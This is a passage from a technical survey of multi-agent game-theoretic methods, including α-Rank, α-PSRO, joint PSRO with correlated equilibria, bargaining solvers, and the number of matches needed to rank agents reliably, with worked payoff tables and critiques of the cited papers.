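| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.01 |
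| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.01 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| X | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

X narrowly beats every other strategy, so α-Rank gives it the entire score in the full game. Suppose PSRO starts with only C, uses α-Rank with a very large α as its solver, and adds ordinary best responses.

1. The best response to C is D, which earns 10.
2. D beats C, so α-Rank puts all its weight on D. The best response is A.
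3. A beats both C and D, so it gets all the weight. The best response is B.
4. The four strategies now form cycles, and α-Rank gives 30% to A, 40% to B, 20% to C and 10% to D. Against this mixture C earns 38.7, mostly from its huge win over B, while X earns 0.01. The best response is C, which is already in the population, so the loop stops.

The paper gives the shares in step 4 as 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares don't balance the flows into and out of each strategy, but C is the best response either way.

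A Nash solver would have found X. At an equilibrium of the four-strategy table, none of the four strategies earns more than zero, so X, which earns 0.01, is the best response. The failure comes from combining α-Rank, which does not account for the size of a win, with an oracle that selects strategies mostly by the size of their wins.

### Preference-based best responses

Muller and colleagues therefore changed the oracle too. A preference-based best response is the strategy that beats the largest share of the population, as weighted by α-Rank:

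score(σ) = Σᵢ πᵢ × [1 if σ beats sᵢ, otherwise 0]

Here πᵢ is the α-Rank share of strategy sᵢ. The score measures how much of the time a rare mutant playing σ would find a resident it can displace. The last step of the example is now different.

| Strategy | Beats | Score with the printed shares | Score with the recalculated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| B | A, D | 1/2 | 0.4 |
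| C | B | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| D | C | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| X | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |

X has the highest score, so the oracle adds it, and α-Rank then gives it all the weight. α-PSRO is the combination of α-Rank with this oracle.

When each player has a separate population, the score for a player's strategy is the total weight of the profiles at which that player would gain by switching to it. If the table has several sink components, the oracle computes a separate response to each one, so a round can add several policies per player.

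### What α-PSRO guarantees

With a single population, α-PSRO always finds at least part of the full game's sink component. If the population doesn't yet contain any of the component's strategies, each of those strategies beats everything in the population and scores 1. A strategy already in the population can't beat itself, so it scores less than 1, and the oracle must choose a member of the component. But if the component is a cycle of many strategies, the loop may stop after finding a smaller cycle inside it.

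With several populations, α-PSRO also finds part of a sink component if it reaches one of the component's profiles, but it may never do so. Muller and colleagues give a three-player example whose only sink is the profile (3, 2, 3), where each number is one player's strategy. Starting from (2, 1, 1), the loop adds strategy 2 for player 2, strategy 2 for player 3 and strategy 1 for player 1. Player 1 would now gain by switching to strategy 2 at both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), but by switching to strategy 3 only at (1, 2, 1). Strategy 2 therefore scores higher, but player 1 already has it, so the loop stops without adding strategy 3, which player 1 needs to reach (3, 2, 3).

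A novelty condition fixes this by restricting the oracle to strategies that are new to the population and have a positive score. In the example, only strategy 3 qualifies. With the condition, α-PSRO always ends with at least one complete sink component. However, it can't stop early, and in a game with many cycles the component may include most of the profiles.

Reinforcement learning is also not well suited to this oracle, because it normally maximises average payoff rather than the number of opponents beaten. The two goals coincide in symmetric win-or-lose games where a given pair of strategies always produces the same result, but they can differ in poker, where the cards change from hand to hand.

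### How α-Rank relates to Nash equilibrium

Muller and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has at least one Nash equilibrium that uses only strategies with a positive α-Rank score. The proof takes an equilibrium of the game restricted to the sink component. Every strategy outside the component loses to every strategy inside it, so no outside strategy can gain against that equilibrium. They also prove that if all wins are the same size, every equilibrium uses only strategies in the component. That condition looks unnecessary if ties count as arrows in both directions, as in the previous section. The restricted equilibrium would earn a positive payoff against any mixture that includes an outside strategy, so the mixture could not be an equilibrium, because no strategy earns a positive payoff against an equilibrium of such a game.

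An agent with a positive α-Rank score need not be part of a Nash equilibrium, even in a zero-sum game. Agent D in the previous section gets a positive score because it wins 51% of its games against A, but the Nash equilibrium excludes it. Outside zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium can also include profiles that α-Rank excludes. In Chicken, α-Rank gives weight only to the two profiles in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, while the mixed equilibrium also gives weight to the profiles in which both drivers do the same thing.

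### Random games and poker

The new oracle's main test used randomly generated games with two to five players and up to 30 strategies per player. The largest games had more than 24 million profiles. Muller and colleagues generated a million games of each size and ran both oracles ten times on each game, from random starting points. They then measured what share of the profiles that α-Rank favoured in the final table belonged to a sink component of the full game. This share was usually above 95% or below 5%. Preference-based responses found more of the true components than ordinary best responses did at every size.

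The poker experiments used ordinary best responses, so they tested α-Rank as a solver but not the new oracle. In two-player Kuhn poker, NashConv fell about equally fast with α-Rank, an exact Nash solver and projected replicator dynamics, and more slowly with equal weights. α-Rank was also competitive with the Nash solver in two-player Leduc. In Kuhn poker with three to five players, α-Rank and the projected dynamics again performed similarly. In three-player Leduc, α-Rank was fastest, and equal weights came second for most of the run, though the projected dynamics caught up late in the run.

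That last comparison may unfairly favor α-Rank, because the projected dynamics ran with γ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is practically no floor. Lanctot and colleagues got their best poker results with γ between 0.1 and 0.4.

NashConv is also an odd measure for a solver that doesn't aim at Nash equilibrium. It shows that α-Rank produces populations that are hard to exploit, but not that they contain a sink component. Checking for a sink component directly requires the response graph of the whole game, which is practical only for small games. Researchers still rely on distance from Nash in games with more players. Li and colleagues used it in 2026 to score their machine-written solvers on three- and four-player poker. Nash solvers also remain common. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) lists them and regret-minimising dynamics as the typical choices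 for games with any number of players.

The experiments also discarded part of α-Rank's output. α-Rank scores whole profiles, but ordinary PSRO needs a separate distribution for each player, so the earlier work reduced the profile scores to each player's own shares, as Marris and colleagues point out. In the concert game, α-Rank splits its weight evenly between the two meetings. Under the separated shares, each friend tosses a coin independently, and they miss each other half the time.

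### Correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibria preserve the correlation between the players' choices. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each can go or wait. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and both get −10 if they crash. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. On average, they crash in 1 of every 121 meetings and both wait in 100 of them, and each driver's average payoff is zero. In each of the other two Nash equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits.

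A traffic light does better by signaling one driver to go and the other to wait, with each driver going half the time. A driver with a green light earns 1 by going and 0 by waiting, and a driver with a red light earns 0 by waiting and −10 by going, so neither gains by disobeying. Each driver averages 0.5.

More generally, a trusted device draws a profile from a publicly known distribution σ and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. For every player, every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

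Σ_b σ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0

where b is what the others are told and u is the player's payoff. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the device before they see its recommendation. The sum then runs over a as well as b, so a gain from disobeying one recommendation can be offset by losses from disobeying others.

For example, the drivers could have a third option, to wait and honk, with a payoff 0.1 lower than waiting. A device could signal both to honk 10% of the time and otherwise work as a normal traffic light. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, since each driver averages 0.44 by following the device and at most 0 by committing to a single move. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a driver signaled to honk would do better by just waiting.

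Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The conditions are linear in σ, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium for any number of players in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

### Choosing one equilibrium

A game may have infinitely many correlated equilibria, so the solver still has to choose one. Marris and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(profile)², which favours spreading the weight over many profiles. This equilibrium is always unique, and a quadratic program finds it. Maximising the players' total payoff doesn't always identify a single equilibrium, since in a zero-sum game they all have the same total. Maximising entropy has a similar effect to maximising Gini impurity but is slower to compute.

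Spreading the weight can lower the players' payoffs, as the junction example shows. A stricter version of the rule first makes disobedience as unattractive as possible, then maximises Gini impurity among the distributions that achieve this.

| | Crash | One goes | Both wait | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 0.8% | 16.5% | 82.6% | 0 |
| Maximum Gini | 3.3% | 65.4% | 31.3% | 0 |
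| Maximum Gini, strictest version | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

The plain version allows crashes up to the point where a driver with a green light gains nothing by going. This would be a poor rule for a real junction, but it may be reasonable for training because a new policy then faces more varied opponents.

Copies of a policy distort this choice. In a game where all payoffs are equal and each player has two policies, maximum Gini gives each policy half of its player's weight. If one player gets a copy of a policy, the original and its copy together get two thirds of that player's weight. Marris and colleagues note that their training loop often produces repeated policies, and they describe a way to merge exact copies and adjust the objective so that the solution stays the same. This method doesn't help with near-copies.

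### Joint PSRO

Joint PSRO uses a correlated equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium of the payoff table as its meta-strategy. Each training episode draws the other players' policies jointly from that equilibrium, so the learner trains against combinations that occur in it. With a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one new policy per round. With a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a new policy for every recommendation it might receive, because each recommendation gives information about what the others will do. If every policy stays in use, the number per player then roughly doubles each round and passes 2,000 after ten rounds. In the experiments, Marris and colleagues kept only the most profitable new policy for each player.

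They prove that the first version converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game and the second to a correlated equilibrium. The proof uses the same argument as for double oracle and assumes exact payoffs and best responses. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential.

The experiments also used exact payoffs and responses, and each run was limited to six hours. In three-player Kuhn poker, all the correlated solvers found policies that could support an equilibrium. Projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank did too, though α-Rank was slow enough to reach the time limit.

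Trade Comm was harder. Two players each hold a secret item, exchange one message, and both score a point if they then request compatible trades. Many message codes work equally well, and learners easily settle for one that covers only some items. Every solver that computed an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible score, but one that approximated it did not. Projected replicator dynamics and equal weights made no progress, while α-Rank did unexpectedly well.

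In Sheriff, a smuggler offers bribes to an official who may search the cargo. The coarse version found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, worth 13.64 to the smuggler and 2 to the sheriff. Under the stricter definition, the best equilibrium is worth only 0.82 and 0, and joint PSRO found that as well. The higher payoffs are available only if both players commit to obeying their instructions before they know them.

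Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this evidence came from a few small research games. In larger games, training a separate network for every policy takes too much computation. Their version, NeuPL-JPSRO, stores all policies in one network and selects among them with a short list of numbers. Sharing a network lets new policies reuse skills such as moving and remembering, but training one policy can change another. For example, if a player has only faced an opponent who goes left, training hasn't determined how it responds to a move to the right. Later updates may alter that response, so policies training against this player face an opponent whose behaviour changes. The method therefore trains against a frozen copy of the network each round and penalises changes to existing policies. It converged about as fast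 as exact joint PSRO in small games, and Liu and colleagues also applied it to simulated robot control and a visual game of capture-the-flag.

### Bargaining solvers

An equilibrium can still be a bad deal for everyone. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, tried solvers based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, which maximise

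(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is what player i gets if there is no deal. In the concert game, going to Bach together gives 3 × 2 = 6. Choosing between the concerts with a shared coin toss gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the joint version of the solver picks the coin toss. Nothing in the formula prevents a player from gaining by breaking the deal. A variant avoids this by using the product only to choose among correlated equilibria.

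The solvers' clearest success was in Colored Trails, a negotiation game in which two players make offers to a third. Li, Lanctot and colleagues measured how far each solver's outcomes fell short of the Pareto frontier, where no player can do better without another doing worse. Bargaining solvers took five of the top six places, and the joint version came first.

They also compared 16 solvers on 12 benchmark games, and none was best in every game. Regret matching and projected replicator dynamics were good defaults in competitive games. Correlated solvers also reduced NashConv well in these games, but some became unstable or failed as the payoff table grew. In Sheriff, solvers based on bargaining or total payoff gave the players a much higher combined payoff than most other solvers did. The choice of oracle sometimes mattered a great deal. In three-player Leduc, exact best responses reduced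 NashConv to about a tenth of the level reached with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

In another experiment, people negotiated with trained agents over books, hats and balls for real money. When two people played each other, they averaged 6.93 points each. The best agent and its human partners averaged 6.69, and the difference was within the margin of error. PSRO had trained that agent with a maximum Gini solver, and the bargaining product only guided its search for moves, so this result isn't evidence for the bargaining solvers. A more competitive agent, also trained with maximum Gini, averaged 5.30 with its human partners. The two agents differed in what their search maximised and in how the researchers extracted a final player from the population, so those choices probably mattered more than the solver.

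### Guarantees, costs and shared signals

All these methods need payoffs for every profile in the table, but they differ in how much computation they take to solve it. With five players and ten policies each, α-Rank takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps in the worst case. The constraints for a correlated equilibrium have about five million non-zero entries, a large but manageable number.

| Method | What it has found when it stops, with exact payoffs and responses | Solving the table | Signal during play |
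|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with a Nash solver | A Nash equilibrium | No fast general method | Not needed |
| α-PSRO with the novelty condition | A complete sink component | At most cubic in the number of profiles | Not needed if players use separate shares |
| Joint PSRO | A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Linear or quadratic program | Needed |
| PSRO with a joint bargaining solver | No equilibrium guarantee | Gradient ascent | Needed |

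In joint PSRO, the device recommends a whole policy, so it has to communicate with the players only once, before the game starts. The players still need that signal. If the two drivers lose their traffic light and each goes half the time independently, they crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2.25 each. Even with a signal, the players must first accept the distribution from which the device draws.

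α-PSRO avoids the need for a signal partly by leaving open how anyone should play. If players turn α-Rank's shares into separate mixed strategies, nothing guarantees that the result is stable or pays well.

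## Ranking from noisy results and in very large games

The guarantees for α-PSRO and joint PSRO assume exact payoffs. In practice, payoffs are estimated, and α-Rank is unusually sensitive to estimation errors. At large α, a few unlucky games in a close match-up can reverse an arrow in the response graph and change every score.

If D, one of the four invented agents from the first section, won 49% of its games against A instead of 10%, A would still beat D on average, so the α-Rank scores wouldn't change. But after 100 games, D would be ahead about 38% of the time. The table gives the scores an analyst would report in that case, and the scores if B, which truly beats C, lost its series against C by chance.

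| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| D seems to beat A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| C seems to beat B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Getting the arrow between A and D right 95% of the time would take about 6,800 games.

A smaller α softens these jumps. *α-Rank-Collections* (Pieroth and Bichler, 2022) proves that the scores change smoothly with the payoffs at any finite α, though they may jump in the infinite-α limit. But lowering α weakens the method's link to sink components.

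### How many matches are enough

In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues measured the effect of noise on two payoff tables, one from the ten soccer agents of the α-Rank study and one from three-player Kuhn poker with three agents per player. They treated each table as the truth, so they knew the correct ranking, and drew a random winner for each simulated match. At finite α, both tables needed around 1,000 matches per cell for reasonably accurate scores, and the number rose with α.

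They also proved how many matches are enough at infinite α. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the payoffs of any two strategies that a player could use against the same opponents. The argument has three steps:

1. If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of the true one, every comparison comes out right, and so does every arrow.
2. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that N independent matches give an estimate off by Δ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−NΔ²/8M²).
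3. With |S| profiles and K players there are |S|K estimates. If each fails with probability at most δ/(|S|K), the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

Solving for N gives the number of matches per profile:

N > 8M² log(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

With M = 1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a two-player game with ten agents per player requires about 7,200 matches per cell, or 0.7 million in all. With a hundred agents per player, it requires about 10,900 per cell and 109 million in all. Most of the increase comes from the number of cells, since the matches per cell grow only logarithmically. Halving the gap Δ quadruples the matches per cell.

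The figure for a hundred agents is far too low, because a gap of 0.1 is impossible with that many agents. A player's hundred possible payoffs against one opponent all lie between −1 and 1, so the closest two can be at most 2/99, or about 0.02, apart. Even with evenly spaced payoffs, the bound is about 266,000 matches per cell and 2.7 billion in all, and real payoffs are not evenly spaced. If they fell at random between −1 and 1, the closest two of ten would be about 0.02 apart on average, and the closest two of a hundred about 0.0002.

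A ranking that uses a single population, as the original soccer ranking did, needs much less data because it depends only on which agent wins each pairing. The agents' payoffs against a common opponent don't have to differ. If the stronger agent in every pairing wins at least 55% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality gives the following totals for the same 5% risk of error.

| | Match-ups | Matches for each | Total |
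|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 45 | 1,500 | 67,000 |
| A hundred agents | 4,950 | 2,400 | 12 million |

Here too, closely matched pairs become more likely as a population grows, especially if training keeps adding near-copies. Exact copies are worse because they tie, and no sampling rule is guaranteed to resolve a tie in finite time. Rowland and colleagues therefore exclude ties from their analysis.

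Noisy results affect Elo less, because evenly matched agents get similar ratings. A bound in the same paper shows that 1,500 matches per pair are enough to bring the predicted average win rates of ten agents within about five percentage points of what unlimited data would give, with 95% confidence, however close the agents are. The bound for α-Rank at finite α has no practical use, because one of its factors exceeds 10²² even for a table of ten profiles.

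### Choosing matches as results come in

A fixed plan spends as many matches on a 90–10 pairing as on a 51–49 one. Rowland and colleagues therefore proposed ResponseGraphUCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It works as follows:

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Pick a profile from an unsettled pair, play one match, and update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
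3. Remove every pair whose two intervals no longer overlap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty, then run α-Rank on the averages.

Checking the intervals after every match creates many chances for a wrong conclusion, so the intervals have to be wider than usual. In the correctness proof, the failure probability allowed for each interval shrinks with the cube of the number of matches. For the soccer table with δ = 0.05, it is below 2 in 100 trillion by the thousandth match of a comparison. With these intervals, the whole response graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case number of matches still grows roughly as 1/Δ², as in the fixed plan, so any saving comes from pairs with wide gaps, which drop off the list early.

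The largest measured reduction in matches came from symmetry. In a game with two players and two strategies, the algorithm needed 244 matches at 90% confidence, while a version that used the game's symmetry needed 20, all in one cell. An agent must break even against itself, so the cells that pair an agent with itself need no matches. Each result between different agents also fills in the cell with the seats reversed. A relaxed rule allows the two intervals to overlap slightly. On random two-player games, it cut the number of matches by about a factor of ten and produced few wrong arrows, but it has no guarantee.

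The soccer table was much harder. Treated as a game between two populations, it has 900 comparisons, and the strict versions of the algorithm reached their limit of 100,000 matches. One rule for choosing matches is to keep playing an unsettled pair until it is resolved. With a strict error tolerance, this rule used most of the matches on a few close pairs and left the rest barely played. A looser tolerance gave fewer wrong arrows overall because the algorithm moved on to other pairs sooner. In poker, the errors varied more from run to run, which Rowland and colleagues tentatively attribute to a larger share of gaps near zero.

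### From payoff intervals to ranking intervals

If the matches run out before the list is empty, an analyst can still report the range of scores consistent with the remaining uncertainty. The following ranges are for the four invented agents.

| Unsettled match-ups | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 20–33% | 33–40% | 30–33% | 0–10% |
| A–D and B–C | 0–33% | 0–40% | 30–100% | 0–10% |

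If only the A–D result is uncertain, B is certain to get at least a share of first place, but if the B–C result is uncertain too, B might score nothing.

The number of possible response graphs doubles with each unsettled match-up and exceeds a billion at thirty, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Rowland and colleagues use the fact that a profile's score equals 1 divided by the average number of steps the Markov chain takes to return to it. The score is therefore highest when the arrows are directed to bring the chain back as quickly as possible, and lowest when they delay its return the most. Finding these directions is a shortest-path problem with random moves. Each arrow must have the same direction for both profiles it connects, and constraints of this type can make such problems NP-hard. Rowland and colleagues prove that dropping the constraint here leaves the answer unchanged,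 so linear programming can find it.

These are worst-case ranges, and they can be very wide. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses the bootstrap, which is less pessimistic. The bootstrap draws new sets of matches at random from the recorded ones, recalculates α-Rank for each set, and reports the range that covers most of the results. If two agents' ranges overlap substantially, the study does not rank one above the other.

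### Saving matches with stronger assumptions

ResponseGraphUCB can use matches to determine arrows that have no effect on the ranking. Suppose a fifth agent, E, also loses to A, B and C. Then D and E both score zero, whichever of them beats the other, but the algorithm must still determine which one wins before it can stop. In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) avoid this by choosing each match for its expected effect on the scores.

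Their method starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible payoff tables that can include beliefs about which payoffs are likely to be similar. For each cell, it simulates several possible results. For each result, it updates the distribution, draws many payoff tables from it, and computes α-Rank for every table. It then plays the next real match in the cell expected to leave the least uncertainty about α-Rank, measured by entropy. On small test games, the method performed competitively with ResponseGraphUCB.

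Choosing one cell in a game with four strategies per player takes 16 × 10 × 500 = 80,000 α-Rank calculations. Rashid and colleagues argue that this is a minor burden when matches are slow, since a game of chess can take 40 minutes and one of Dota 2 up to two hours. They also tested a criterion that needs less computation, and it performed competitively. Both criteria depend on the initial beliefs. If these wrongly make the outcome of a match-up look certain, the method may not play it often enough to correct the error.

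With hundreds of agents, even one match per pair may be too many. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, play a random selection of pairs in a two-player game and estimate the rest of the payoff table from the results. They assume that agents with similar skills get similar payoffs, so that the table has low rank. A table's rank is the smallest number r of its rows such that every row is a weighted sum of those r rows. If payoffs are differences between ratings, the rank is 2. The number of cells needed is proportional to nr log n for n agents. With 1,000 agents and rank 2, nr log n is about 14,000, compared with 499,500 pairs.

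Some games fit the assumption better than others, as the ranks listed by Du and colleagues show.

| Game | Policies | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Disc game (artificial) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Blotto | 1,001 | 50 |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 880 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 888 | 888 |

The method may still work on a full-rank table, because a few patterns may account for most of the variation. Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar table with rank 32, and on selected real games they used 60–80% fewer cells. Those tests had noise-free payoffs. Their guarantee for noisy payoffs contains the same enormous factor as the finite-α bound above.

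Near-copies of agents distort α-Rank's scores, but they make low-rank completion easier because their rows are almost identical and add little to the matrix's rank. However, a low-rank approximation tends to smooth away exceptions, such as an otherwise weak agent's narrow win over the strongest one. At large α, that single win can decide which agents belong to the sink component. Rowland and colleagues tried a similar approach on the soccer table and generally got the smallest ranking errors by completing the log-odds instead of the win rates. They suggest the approach for cases where it is impractical to play every profile even once.

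α-Rank-Collections, the method of Pieroth and Bichler, deals with a different uncertainty, which more matches can't remove. In school admissions, for instance, an analyst may know which schools a student prefers but not how strongly. The method draws possible payoffs from a probability distribution, runs α-Rank on each resulting game and averages the scores.

The simplest example is a contest over a resource in which each player can fight (Hawk) or give way (Dove). With probability p, a player minds losing a fight so little that fighting is always the better choice. Otherwise, the player would rather give way to a Hawk. If both players are of the first type, α-Rank gives the whole score to the profile in which both fight. If only one is, the whole score goes to the profile in which that player fights and the other gives way. If neither is, the two profiles with one Hawk get half each. Averaged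 over the types, the scores are p² for both fighting, (1 − p²)/2 for each profile with one Hawk, and 0 for both giving way. At p = 0.98, the profiles with one Hawk have a combined score of about 4%.

The result depends on knowing p, and the average can hide how different the possible games are. At p = 0.7, the outcome with both players fighting averages 49%, although it scores either 0% or 100% in each possible game.

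### Sampling for rankings in 2025 and 2026

Current rankings use far fewer matches than the bounds require. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses α-Rank to compare 16 algorithms, with at least 100 games per pair in two-player games. If an algorithm's true win rate against another is 55% and there are no draws, it has about a 13% chance of losing more than half of 100 games. The 16 algorithms form 120 pairs, so if many pairs are closely matched, a few arrows are likely to point the wrong way. For four-player games, the study uses symmetry to reduce 65,536 profiles to 3,876 combinations.

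*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) chooses matches adaptively for language-model agents, because completing every pairing in its ten games would have cost another $2.4 million. To test the scheduler, the researchers replayed it on a chess tournament of 6,120 games in which 18 models had played all their pairings. The scheduler skipped 76% of the games, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.9965 with the full ranking, which is also an estimate, based on about 40 games per pair. The researchers also ran simulations in which they assigned strengths to 10 to 50 agents and tested whether the scheduler could recover them.

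When cycles are unimportant, estimating a single strength per agent takes much less data than estimating a response graph, because every game an agent plays helps estimate the same number. This may partly explain why *Active Evaluation of General Agents* found Elo consistently reliable at reducing ranking errors with limited data, despite its known faults.

### The dispute over computing cost

Even with exact payoffs, a ranking can require too much computation, because N players with k strategies each have kᴺ profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues described α-Rank as tractable, unlike Nash equilibrium, because its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) objected in *αα-Rank* that a polynomial in kᴺ is still exponential in N. With two strategies each, ten players have 1,024 profiles and thirty have over a billion.

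According to Yang and colleagues, the original authors replied that the input to α-Rank is the payoff table, which already has an entry for every profile. Yang and colleagues think the input should be the list of each player's strategies, which has only N × k entries. They compare the reply to calling the travelling salesman problem easy because one can search a list of all possible routes in time proportional to its length.

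This part of the dispute is only about what counts as the input. Both sides accept that there are kᴺ profiles and that the calculation is polynomial in that number. It is common to measure running time against the size of the payoff table, and the claim that linear programming finds correlated equilibria in polynomial time relies on the same convention. Under this convention the contrast with Nash equilibrium holds, since finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players.

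The comparison with the travelling salesman problem is also imperfect, because there a short table of distances determines the length of every route. In a general game, the payoff of one profile cannot be inferred from the payoff of another, so any method that needs all of them must read at least kᴺ numbers. Yang and colleagues are still right about the practical problem, because someone has to fill in the payoff table before α-Rank can start.

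Their dollar estimates are less reliable. They put the cost of building the transition matrix for about 20 players with 8 strategies each at a trillion dollars. Their own formula, 10 × kᴺ × N(k − 1) operations, gives only about $72,000 at their price of $0.90 an hour for a chip that performs 5.6 trillion operations a second. The cost does grow exponentially, but it doesn't pass a trillion dollars until 28 players. Memory would run out much sooner, since the matrix for 20 players has more than 10²⁰ non-zero entries. They also estimate that the payoffs for seven Go agents cost $207 million. That estimate uses the networks' training time, so it appears to include the cost of creating the agents, which doesn't depend on the ranking method.

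If the 20 players are interchangeable, the 8²⁰ profiles reduce to 888,030 combinations, but this reduction isn't possible when every player has a different role.

### A stochastic version of α-Rank

αα-Rank, the alternative that Yang and colleagues propose, avoids storing the transition matrix. The long-run shares x satisfy x = xC, where C is the matrix, so the method treats the squared difference between x and xC as an error to minimise. At each step it picks one profile at random, computes only the part of the matrix that concerns it, and adjusts x to reduce the error.

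The vector x still has one entry per profile, so Yang and colleagues add a version of double oracle in which each new strategy is a best response to the current top-ranked profile. In the worst case, it adds every strategy. In the abstract, they claim that time and memory grow linearly with the number of players, but in the detailed account they claim this only for the time and memory each step takes, and say they do not claim any theoretical reduction in running time.

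The self-driving test had five simulated cars with five driving policies each, or 3,125 profiles. Yang and colleagues had trained some policies to drive sensibly and others dangerously, so they knew that the best profile was five sensible drivers. Both versions of the method found it. The test confirms that the method works, but it doesn't show that the method was needed, since Pieroth and Bichler report that ordinary α-Rank takes about 43 seconds on a game of that size. Ordinary α-Rank takes over six minutes on a game with 7,776 profiles, and if the trend continued, it would take more than two days on a game with five players and ten strategies each.

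The larger test used the Ising model, a physics model of magnetism, with 25 spins on a grid. Each spin was a player that could point up or down, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33 million, profiles. A player's payoff depended on whether it pointed the same way as the others. At low temperatures the spins settle into an ordered pattern, which breaks down above a certain temperature. The top-ranked profiles changed at the same temperature as in a standard physics simulation. The calculation ran on a single machine with 64 GB of memory.

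The Ising model is a favourable case because a short formula gives every payoff exactly, so the method can compute the payoffs it needs on demand, without any matches being played. Rashid and colleagues point out that αα-Rank assumes in general that payoffs are noise-free and easy to obtain, so it doesn't address the sampling problem. Both tests also checked only the top of the ranking. According to Pieroth and Bichler, Yang and colleagues conjecture that even identifying α-Rank's top profile is NP-hard.

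## Whether adding agents improves a population

Each round of PSRO adds agents trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Even so, a mixture that nothing in the payoff table can beat may become more exploitable in the full game as the table grows, as in the four-strategy example in the first section. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example with three strategies, and the payoffs below reproduce its results.

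| | vs P | vs Q | vs R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with P alone. Each could gain 1 by switching to Q, so NashConv is 2. Once both have added Q, the equilibrium of the table puts all its weight on Q, because Q beats P. In the full game R beats Q by 2, so NashConv doubles to 4. It drops to zero only after both players add R.

The solver causes the problem, since Q itself is a useful addition. A mixture of two thirds P and one third Q loses at most 2/3 to any opponent. Its NashConv is 4/3, lower than before Q was added. The equilibrium differs from this mixture because P has no advantage over Q in the two-strategy table.

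Adding a strategy can raise NashConv by any amount. If R beat Q by 100, adding Q would raise NashConv from 2 to 200, while the best mixture of P and Q, about 99% P, would keep it just under 2. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) points out that this is a problem mainly in large games, where the loop can't be run long enough to add every strategy.

Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's policies can achieve when opponents can play any policy in the full game. Adding an agent can never raise it, because all the old mixtures are still available. The new agent may also leave it unchanged, as an exact clone of an existing agent always does.

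### Judging a population by the solver that built it

The first section mentioned the advice to assess rival populations with the same solver, rather than each with the solver that built it. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Its smallest example is a symmetric zero-sum game in which strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3, strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2, and strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 0.1. Strategy 2 never loses, so the equilibrium is to always play it. When fictitious play and double oracle both start from strategy 1, these payoffs give the following NashConv values.

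| Round | Fictitious play: population | Equal weights | Equilibrium | Double oracle: population | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 1, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.73 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.05 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

Judging each method by its own solver would put fictitious play ahead in round 2, with a score of 3 against 4, even though the two populations are identical. Fictitious play's score improves again in round 3, although it has only added a second copy of strategy 3. In round 4 its score is still 2.05, even though its population now contains the equilibrium.

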